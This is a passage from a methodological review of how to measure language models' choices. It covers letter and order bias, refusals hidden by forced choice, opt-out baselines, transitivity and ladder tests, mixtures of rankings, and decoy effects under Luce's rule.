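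PriDe reduced bias well with little computation, and the priors hardly changed when the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the questions. They also carried over reasonably well between subject areas. But the method needs answer probabilities, which the researchers had to approximate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers per prompt.

Reusing one model's prior for another would be risky, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even within families of models trained on the same data. Adding five worked examples to the prompt also made Llama 30B lean towards C instead of away from it. A study of fine-tuning should therefore estimate the prior again for each model and each prompt. Otherwise, a change in letter bias could be mistaken for a change in preference.

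### How often answers flip, and where they go

Dividing out the prior corrects the overall balance between letters, but it does much less to make individual answers consistent. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and asked every question once per rotation. They separated two quantities:

- The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes between rotations.
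- The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares.

If a model picks the same option in every rotation, its picks land once on each letter. Only questions that flip can make the totals uneven, which gives an exact formula:

Standard deviation of all letter shares = flip rate × skew

Two models can therefore have the same overall bias score and behave very differently. A flip rate of 40% with a skew of 0.05 gives a score of 0.02, and so does a flip rate of 10% with a skew of 0.20.

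Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question with its options in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows average changes for questions with at least three options. The percentages come from average changes in the logarithms. The last column shows how much accuracy varies when all correct answers move from one letter to another.

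| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points |
| Order and its reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points |

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged because 3.5% of questions stopped flipping while 2.7% started. With the reversal method, 15.9% stopped and 0.9% started. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping under reversal settled on a wrong answer, so a stable answer was not necessarily a better one. In preference tests, combining orders can also turn a model's two different picks into one stable pick, and a researcher who reports only the combined pick hides the disagreement.

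Answers flipped most often when the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities distinguished questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers stayed the same with a median AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preference tests may therefore produce more flips than exams, because many preference questions offer options that a model has little reason to choose between.

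With commercial models, some apparent order effects are random variation. Ok and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often three OpenAI models changed their answers when the option order stayed the same and when it changed. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol differed 1.7% of the time between repeats and 1.6% between orders. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed (21.0%, against 16.8% between repeats).

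### Do larger models and reasoning solve the problem?

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They placed the correct answers to MMLU questions under each letter in turn and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Larger models didn't always have smaller gaps. The gap was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4.

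Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change GPT-5.2's. Large gaps remained in other languages even with this instruction. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. With five worked examples and no reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose to 56.9 points.

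Li and colleagues conclude that models with a built-in thinking mode have almost no position bias. On multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias without thinking. The option letters always stayed in alphabetical order, so the study's measure of position bias also includes bias toward particular letters. Similar accuracy wherever the correct option is placed doesn't guarantee that individual answers are stable, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out.

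Reasoning might reduce order effects less for preferences than for questions with a correct answer. It can lead a model to the correct answer whatever the order, but a choice between an owl and a dolphin may have no such answer to work out. Testing a particular model in both orders would easily show whether this is true of that model.

### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects in forced choices often reflect indifference between the options. In their example, GPT-4o chose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It picked A in both orders, so it took whichever option came first. At $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picked the car in both. When the models had no strong preference, GPT-4o generally leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B.

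When a model always picks A, averaging over both orders gives each option a 50% share, which is correct if the model is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues found that, across a wide range of models, averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. They consider this strong evidence that models have learned to indicate neutrality by always picking A or always picking B.

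The average alone can't test this claim, because different behaviours produce the same average:

| Behaviour | Owl's share as A | Owl's share as B | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Leans towards the owl in both orders | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Always picks the owl as A, picks at random otherwise | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50 points |

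A report should therefore give the difference between the results for the two option orders as well as their mean. If training turned a model that always picks the option labelled A into one that picks at random, the mean would stay at 50% and wouldn't show the change.

A constant pull towards the letter A is another, simpler explanation for the better fit. Suppose this pull adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option is listed as A. If two options are equally attractive, the model picks A 95% of the time in either order. If one option leads by 6, the model picks it more than 99.9% of the time as A and still 95% of the time as B. This reproduces GPT-4o's choices between the car and the money without assuming that the model has a strategy for expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders would still improve the fit, because Thurstone's model has no term for a pull towards a letter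 and so can't represent the answers from a single order.

A constant pull toward A would also make GPT-4o pick A in both orders over a range of amounts. For example, it might take the money from $2,000 upwards when the money comes first, but only from $6,000 upwards when it comes second. It would then pick A at every amount in between, so its answers at $3,000 would not show that $3,000 and the car were equally attractive. From the three amounts in the example, we can tell only that the edges of this range lie somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

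Other differences could contribute to the better fit. Asking each question in both orders gives twice as many answers as asking it in one, which reduces sampling error. If the researchers also average the held-back choices, those choices can become easier to predict. A fair comparison would use the same number of answers in both conditions and test both sets of utilities on the same choices.

A researcher could test more directly whether a model picks A as a strategy for indicating neutrality by fitting both orders separately with one added term for the letter. If a single constant explained the order effects across all pairs, there would be no need to assume a strategy. Another test would add a "no preference" option, which a model using this strategy should choose on the pairs where it had always picked A.

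The evidence supports a weaker claim, that models tend to choose by the option's letter when the options are close. Ok and colleagues' finding about flips and Zheng and colleagues' observation that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence also support this. Averaging over option orders is good practice whether or not the models learned the behaviour as a signal.

### What happens to refusals and unclear answers

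Forcing a choice can hide a refusal as well as indifference. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times which of two politicians it trusts more, Smith or Jones. The model picks Smith 30 times, picks Jones 10 times, and refuses 60 times. If the researcher drops the refusals, Smith's share is 75%, but that figure is based on only 40 of the 100 responses. If the model had chosen every time, Smith's share could have been anywhere from 30%, with every refusal going to Jones, to 90%, with every refusal going to Smith.

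Now suppose that fine-tuning stops the model from refusing, and it picks each politician 50 times. Smith's share appears to fall by 25 points. The model's leaning may not have changed, because it may have mostly refused when it would otherwise have picked Jones. Excluding refusals is harmless only if they are unrelated to which politician the model would have picked. A report should give the number of refusals before and after training, and the range of shares that would be possible if the model had answered every time.

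Refusals also tend to cluster in tests with many pairs. A model may answer when one task is harmless but refuse when both are harmful. The harmful tasks' scores then depend mostly on comparisons they lose to harmless tasks, and very few answers show how the harmful tasks rank against each other.

Replies that software can't interpret cause similar problems, and a lenient parser can create new ones. When models reasoned before answering, Ok and colleagues' software looked for an explicit final answer and, if it found none, took the last valid letter standing alone in the text. In a preference test, this rule would record "I can't choose between A and B" as a pick of B. Refusals would then appear as a bias towards the last letter mentioned, so a preference test needs a separate category for them.

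Discarding invalid answers can also skew the results. Ok and colleagues counted a question only if the model gave a valid answer in every order. This keeps the orders comparable, but in a preference test it would remove any pair that the model refused in even one order, and the model's answers may be least settled on those pairs.

Some software uses structured output, which restricts the reply to a fixed format, so the model has to return one of the listed options and cannot refuse. Every answer is then valid, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the model was enthusiastic about the option, was indifferent, or would otherwise have refused.

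### An opt-out as the zero point

Pairwise scores have no natural zero, so they can't show whether a model would rather do a task than do nothing. A researcher can provide a reference point by including an opt-out and setting its score to 0. In the Bradley–Terry model, a task then has a positive score if the language model picks it over the opt-out more than half the time. The opt-out can have a letter and a position like any other option, so it also needs to appear in every position.

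Anthropic used this approach in the welfare assessment in its Claude 4 system card, which asked Claude Opus 4 which of two tasks it would rather do. The baselines were an opt-out that would end the conversation and a free choice that let the model write whatever it liked. The model's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. It also preferred free choice to assigned tasks and easy tasks to hard ones, but less strongly.

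Later assessments use many more tasks. *Task Preferences*, a web page summarising part of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes pairwise choices over 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models tested, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Among them, Claude Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between preference and difficulty, and it was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve more agency. These correlations describe how a model ranks tasks, but not which tasks it would rather do than decline. Two models could rank every task identically even if one preferred nearly all of them to opting out and the other preferred only half.

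An independent replication shows how much the response format can matter. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from twelve tasks: the five that Claude Opus 4 had preferred most, the five it had preferred least, "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one version, the models answered in free text and another model identified their choice. In the other, structured output forced them to pick one of the two tasks. The models never had to carry out the tasks.

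With "Do nothing" set to 0, every task's score had the same sign in both models and both formats. The scores differed substantially in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats didn't overlap. The agreement on signs is encouraging, but it was fairly easy to achieve because ten of the tasks came from the extremes of Claude Opus 4's ranking. Tasks with scores near zero would be a harder test.

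Refusals explain part of the difference between the formats. In free text, both models frequently declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which made those tasks' scores very uncertain. When asked to choose between writing Holocaust denial and planning extremist indoctrination in schools, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected both, said the question looked like a test, and denied having a hidden preference between bad options. Structured output would have recorded a preference anyway. But free text also let the models reason before answering, so the replication doesn't establish how much of the difference came from the freedom to refuse.

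The zero point also moved. In the replication's test of two-task sequences, which used structured output only, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the opt-out below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks, possibly because doing nothing is more attractive when the alternative is twice the work. A positive score therefore means only that the model preferred the task to this opt-out, with this wording and this amount of work.

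## Do a model's choices fit one consistent ranking?

The scoring models give each option one number, so they always produce a ranking, even when the choices don't fit one. Suppose a language model picks the owl over the dolphin 75% of the time, the dolphin over the cat 75% of the time, and the cat over the owl 75% of the time. Each animal wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The scores make the language model look indifferent, although it has a clear favourite in each pair.

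The scores would also depend on which pairs the researcher asked about. The owl would rank first if the researcher left out the question about the cat and the owl, and the dolphin would rank first if the question about the owl and the dolphin were left out instead. If a study asked about different pairs before and after training, the scores could change even though the model had not.

### What a consistent ranking requires

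A ranking can represent choices only if they meet two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers the owl to the dolphin and the dolphin to the cat also prefers the owl to the cat. Preferring the cat to the owl instead would make a cycle.

Because a model's answers vary, researchers state transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 50%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that P(x over z) is also at least 50%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

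P(x over z) ≥ max( P(x over y), P(y over z) )

If the owl beats the dolphin and the dolphin beats the cat, the owl should beat the cat by at least as much as the larger of those two margins. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this, because its log-odds add up along the chain. For a model that picks the owl over the dolphin 70% of the time and the dolphin over the cat 80% of the time, three possible results for the remaining pair would mean the following:

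| Owl over cat | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Holds | Holds | Matches the Bradley–Terry prediction |
| 60% | Holds | Fails by 20 points | One ranking, but the scores predict the shares badly |
| 30% | Fails | Fails by 50 points | A cycle |

Researchers can also choose how much error to allow around a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral violations is worse, using seven moral principles, and tests their answers against two standards. The weak utility model requires the choices for every pair to match one ranking at least half the time, and the high certainty model requires 90% agreement. The 60% case in the table passes the first standard and fails the second. A claim that a language model "has a ranking" should state which standard the model met.

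### The case for a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models have coherent preferences and that coherence grows with scale. They measured completeness, one part of coherence, by the average confidence of a model's choices, which was higher in larger models. This shows that larger models were more decisive, but it is a loose measure of completeness, because a chooser can be indifferent between two options and still have complete preferences.

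Transitivity was tested by drawing random sets of three outcomes and calculating the probability that a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This probability fell steeply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

A low cycle rate partly reflects decisiveness, though. If a respondent follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and picks each animal over the next 75% of the time, three single answers form a cycle about 11% of the time. For a respondent who picks each animal over the next 99% of the time, the figure is 0.02%, although both respondents have a perfectly consistent ranking. The cycle rate also depends on the outcomes being compared. Cycles are most likely among options that the respondent values about equally, and a random set from a list that includes a kayak, a $10 gift and a devastating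 asteroid impact is usually easy to order.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to some of the choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. Accuracy rose steadily with model scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The models passed checks for transitivity.

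This is good evidence that one ranking accounts for most of these models' choices. But a prediction in these tests counts as correct if the model favours the predicted option, whether it picks that option 55% or 95% of the time. High accuracy is therefore better evidence for the order of the options than for the distances between their scores. Average accuracy over many pairs can also be high even if a few options are badly misplaced, possibly including the one a study is about.

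### Making an option better step by step

A utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices may not predict how a model will choose when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by gradually improving the options. If a model prefers one option to another, it should normally still do so after the preferred option is improved.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Together with the original, these formed a seven-step ladder meant to vary only one property, such as the severity of a recession. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders by comparing the steps two at a time, judging whether each step changed only the intended property, and sorting all seven steps from a shuffled list. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all three checks.

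The models under test chose between each step and 30 fixed comparison statements. Every pair got 20 trials, ten in each order, so a ladder needed 4,200 answers. For each comparison statement, the results form a curve of seven choice shares, p₁ to p₇. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves that never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 curves. Across the 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% passed. The GPT-5.4 family did better with reasoning switched on:

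| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Average fit of a one-directional curve (R²) | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | On | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |

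The full-size model did worse than mini in both modes, which suggests that coherence doesn't simply increase with model size. In other model families, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 76.0% to 80.1% but lowered the score of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 99% of the time in both modes. Their choices were inconsistent when they compared the steps with something else.

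### How strict is the ladder test?

A curve with one small dip fails just as an erratic one does. In a failing example from the paper, the share rises from 10% to 90% over the seven steps but slips from 50% to 48% along the way. The share could dip at any of the six changes from one step to the next. If each change carried an independent 8% risk of a dip, about 61% of curves would pass, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found.

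They used two less strict measures to investigate the failures. The first was the share of variation (R²) explained by the best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction. It averaged 0.932, so most curves were nearly one-directional, but a falling curve can score as high as a rising one. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks the individual answers for an upward trend, and it found a significant one in 77.2% of curves.

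The researchers also tested whether a ladder step helps to predict choices left out of the fitting. It did for about 95% of the ladders. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the step labels. The models' choices tracked the improvements, even though many curves had dips.

Strict monotonicity can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model prefers saving a child to every version of a better job, it picks the job 0% of the time, whichever version is offered. This is coherent, but it shows little about how the model ranks the versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58.0% of them showed a significant upward trend. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning made both dips and upward trends less common. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves.

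Sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of the dips. The trials used a temperature of 0, and Ajayi and colleagues report that most choice shares were near 0% or 100%. But repeated trials add little information at that temperature. Some dips may come from the ladders themselves. In the researchers' check, only 9 of the original 146 ladders had six steps that were clearly free of unintended changes. The results for another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept those ladders unless they failed another check.

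The results also varied by topic. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion and freedom in their training data. There is little data to support this, since the test had only four ladders about life and species, one about religion and three about personal freedom.

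The ladder results and Mazeika and colleagues' low cycle rates are compatible. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison but picks step 5 less often than step 4 against some other statement, it violates strong stochastic transitivity. This creates a cycle only if the share falls from above 50% to below it, so that the model prefers step 4 to the statement, the statement to step 5, and step 5 to step 4. A drop from 90% to 80% doesn't change the ranking, but it means that a single score for each step can't reproduce the choice shares.

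### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that inconsistent choices may come from a mixture of rankings, each of them consistent. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

- owl, dolphin, cat
- dolphin, cat, owl
- cat, owl, dolphin

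The owl is above the dolphin in the first and third rankings, so the model picks the owl over the dolphin 67% of the time. It also picks the dolphin over the cat 67% of the time, and the cat over the owl 67% of the time. The combined choices form a cycle, even though each answer follows a consistent ranking.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples.

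The first question was whether one ranking with random noise could explain the answers. The test worked as follows:

1. Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate and ordered the items by it.
2. They fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' win rates into a probability. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell.
3. For each set of three items, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity.
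4. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets from the fitted curve and compared their shortfalls with the real one.

In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was larger than noise could explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling different wordings or orders could create such patterns, so the researchers repeated the test with both held fixed. The excess remained statistically significant in every combination they report, but its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With this much data, even a negligible inconsistency can be statistically significant, so the size of the excess matters more than the p-value.

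Two other explanations remain. The first is unequal noise. The test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model lets it vary. Suppose the owl has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while the dolphin and the cat have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. The language model then picks the dolphin over the cat 92% of the time but the owl over the cat only 83% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means form one ranking. Unequal noise of this kind can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, but it could account for many of the milder violations.

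The other explanation is label bias. Chawla and colleagues replaced A and B with random letters, but according to their published algorithm, each item in a pair keeps the same letter through every wording and order. If a model favours the letter A over Q, the item labelled A has an advantage in every answer about that pair. Swapping the order doesn't cancel this bias, and because the letters differ from pair to pair, the result would look like an inconsistent ranking. They mention that the test could be repeated with fixed letters, but they focused on wording and order.

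### Does a mixture predict better?

The mixture model gives each ranking k a weight π_k and its own set of scores θ. It also includes a chance α_k that the language model simply tosses a coin. The probability of picking item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik)) ]

The fraction on the right is the Bradley–Terry formula. With one ranking and no coin tosses, the whole expression reduces to it. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five rankings and summarised the weights as an effective number, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally:

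| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

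An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. Values near 5 also need caution because, when the researchers tested their method on artificial data with known rankings, it reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five.

A more flexible model always fits its own data at least as well as a simpler one, so the mixture was tested on pairs left out of the fitting. It predicted these as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. These results are stronger evidence for a mixture than the violations are, because an arbitrary letter bias in one pair wouldn't help predict the choice in another.

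The comparison still doesn't establish that the models switch between rankings, because both single-ranking models assumed equal noise for all items. A mixture of rankings can fit unequal noise by placing an inconsistently chosen item high in one ranking and low in another. A fairer comparison would include a Thurstone model with a separate standard deviation for each item, which has far fewer parameters than five full rankings.

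A mixture of rankings also can't explain all of the violations. OLMo 3 7B needed only one ranking for half-lives, yet its typical excess shortfall with wording and order held fixed was 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study. A single ranking in this model can't produce violations beyond sampling noise, so something else must have contributed.

### Cycles on questions of fact

Chawla and colleagues describe language models as a "parliament of thoughts". Models learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and the researchers suggest that different rankings reflect different value systems. Their human data fit this explanation. In the moral dilemmas, a ranking that favors children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of people's choices, and one that favors doctors, executives and other high-status people accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled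 the first, with a correlation of 0.68.

But several models also needed multiple rankings for city populations, where values have nothing to do with the answer. Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 3rd in two rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main one. Of the sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% across the task. (An appendix puts the overall rate for this model at 42%, apparently using a different measure, so the contrast is more informative than the level.)

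Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items, and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas. The distinction is plausible, but it depends on knowing what the questions are about, because the statistics look the same in both cases. A model could be as confused about what a moral dilemma describes as about the size of Denver, and a mixture fitted to its answers would still produce several consistent rankings.

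Interpreting the rankings as values would require evidence beyond the choices used to fit them. If a model reasons before answering, it should cite vulnerability when its pick follows one ranking and social status when its pick follows the other. The rankings should also predict choices in new dilemmas involving different people. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings lack independent validation, and suggest analysing reasoning texts or the model's internal activity. They claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

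### What a tester can report

A single score per option is enough if the scores predict held-out choice shares about as accurately as sampling error allows, including for close pairs. The tester can then report each score with its confidence interval and use the scores to estimate shares for untested pairs. The high accuracy in Mazeika and colleagues' test and in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* doesn't meet this standard by itself, because it measures only how well the scores predict which option the model favours, not how often the model chooses it.

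A score with a fit statistic suits the more common case, in which the predicted order is mostly right but the predicted shares are not. The report should give the accuracy on held-out pairs, the average error in the predicted shares, and the rate of cycles, both overall and for the target option, because an overall error rate would hide a case like Denver. If the target appears in many cycles, its choice shares against named distractors are safer to report than its score.

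Several rankings are worth reporting when a mixture of them predicts held-out pairs better than a single ranking with unequal noise, and a second run produces similar rankings and weights. Training could then change the weights without changing the rankings. Suppose a model uses a ranking with the owl first for 60% of its answers and one with the dolphin first for the other 40%. If training reverses these weights, the owl's share against the dolphin drops from 60% to 40%. A single score would show the same drop if the model had come to favour owls less in general. A tester can distinguish the two cases by checking other pairs, because a change in weights alone affects only the pairs on which the rankings disagree.

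## Why does changing the option list change the baseline?

To test whether training makes a model pick owls more often, a researcher needs a baseline, such as the owl's share of the model's choices before training. This baseline depends on the other animals on the list for two reasons. The shares add up to 100%, so the owl's share depends on how popular the other animals are. The list is also part of the prompt, so changing it can change the model's odds of picking one remaining animal over another.

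### Shares have to add up to 100%

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described the simplest case in 1959. Under Luce's rule, each option i has a positive weight w(i), and the probability of picking it is its fraction of the total weight on the list:

P(i) = w(i) / Σ_j w(j)

This is the multinomial logit in another notation, with w(i) = exp(s_i). The rule follows from a single assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which holds that adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged. The derivation takes four steps:

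1. Choose one option as a reference, such as the cat, and give it a weight of 1.
2. Define every other option's weight as its odds against the cat. If a model picks the dolphin twice as often as the cat, the dolphin's weight is 2.
3. IIA makes these odds the same on every list, so P(i) = w(i) × P(cat) on any list that includes the cat.
4. The probabilities add up to 1, so P(cat) = 1 / Σ_j w(j). Putting this into step 3 gives Luce's rule.

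A list without the cat gives the same result, because adding the cat wouldn't change the odds among the other options. Conversely, the rule implies IIA, because dividing P(i) by P(j) cancels the total and leaves w(i) / w(j), whatever else is on the list. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the probabilities.

Suppose that in the starting model the dolphin has a weight of 6, the cat 3 and the owl 1. The owl then gets 1/10 of the picks. If the researcher replaces the dolphin with a weasel, which also has a weight of 1, the owl gets 1/5:

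| List | Dolphin | Cat | Owl | Weasel | Odds of cat to owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, cat, owl | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | 3 to 1 |
| Weasel, cat, owl | – | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Cat, owl | – | 75% | 25% | – | 3 to 1 |

The owl's share doubles although nothing about owls has changed. A researcher who used the first list before training and the second list afterwards would report a doubling even if the training had no effect. Comparing the shares with the chance level wouldn't reveal the mistake, because chance is 33% on both lists.

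Log-odds avoid the problem only if they compare the same two options. The log-odds of the owl against the cat are −1.10 on every list in the table, but the log-odds of the owl against all other options combined rise from −2.20 on the first list to −1.39 on the second.

The list also affects how large a real change looks. If training doubles the owl's weight from 1 to 2, its share rises by 8 points on the list with the dolphin (from 10% to 18%) and by 13 points on the list with the weasel (from 20% to 33%).

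Under Luce's rule, removing an option that has share r divides every other share by 1 − r. Removing the dolphin, which has a 60% share, multiplies the other shares by 2.5. Removing an option with a 2% share would raise the owl's share only from 10% to 10.2%. If a rarely chosen option noticeably affects the other shares, this arithmetic alone cannot explain the effect.

### When the odds themselves change

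In the best-known counterexample to Luce's rule, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so the two options have equal weights. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's rule now gives each option a third, so adding the blue bus would make the commuter drive less often. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

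Adding an option can change the baseline through a similarity effect, in which the new option takes its share mainly from options that resemble it. For example, adding "barn owl" to a list of animals that already includes "owl" might mainly reduce the share of "owl" answers.

Researchers who study human choice have documented two other effects of this kind. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when the list also includes a decoy, which is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than another. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when additions to the list make it the middle one, such as a medium-priced camera between a cheap one and an expensive one.

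A more general formula can represent all three effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build on the universal logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s. It has the same form as the multinomial logit, but an option's utility can depend on the whole list S:

P(j from S) = exp(u_j(S)) / Σ_k exp(u_k(S))

The utility splits into a part that belongs to the option itself and parts that come from the other options:

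u_j(S) = v_j + Σ_k v_j(k) + Σ_{k,l} v_j(k, l) + …

Here v_j(k) is the change in option j's utility when option k is also on the list, and v_j(k, l) is the additional change when k and l are both on the list. v_j(k) is positive if k is a decoy for j and negative if k is a similar competitor. In the bus example, the blue bus lowers the red bus's utility by ln 2, or 0.69, relative to the car. A compromise effect appears as a positive v_j(k, l), because j is in the middle only when there is an option on each side. If all these terms are zero, the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

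Unlike the multinomial logit, the universal logit can fit any choice shares, even across several option lists. Its number of terms grows exponentially with the number of options. It becomes testable only when researchers limit its interaction terms, for example to those between pairs of options.

A model can violate IIA even when the list hasn't changed what it favours. Suppose the commuter tosses a coin each morning to choose between driving and taking a bus and, if it's the bus, boards whichever arrives first. The shares are again 50%, 25% and 25%, but adding the blue bus hasn't changed the commuter's preferences. A language model that switches between several fixed rankings could violate IIA in the same way.

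If choices come from a mixture of fixed rankings, though, adding a competitor can't raise any option's share. This rule, called regularity, holds for each fixed ranking and therefore for any mixture of them. A violation of regularity, such as the attraction effect, is stronger evidence that the list itself influences the choice.

### Decoys in hiring decisions

An early test of decoys on language models used job applications. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and pick the most qualified candidate for one of six jobs. For a nursing job, in which two kinds of experience counted equally, the candidates might be:

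| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy is worse than the target in both respects, but it has more patient-care experience than the competitor. A recruiter has no reason to hire the decoy, and including it adds no information about the other two candidates. The researchers ran each choice with and without the decoy and averaged over all orders of the candidates. They read the answer probabilities directly from GPT-3.5 and sampled 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

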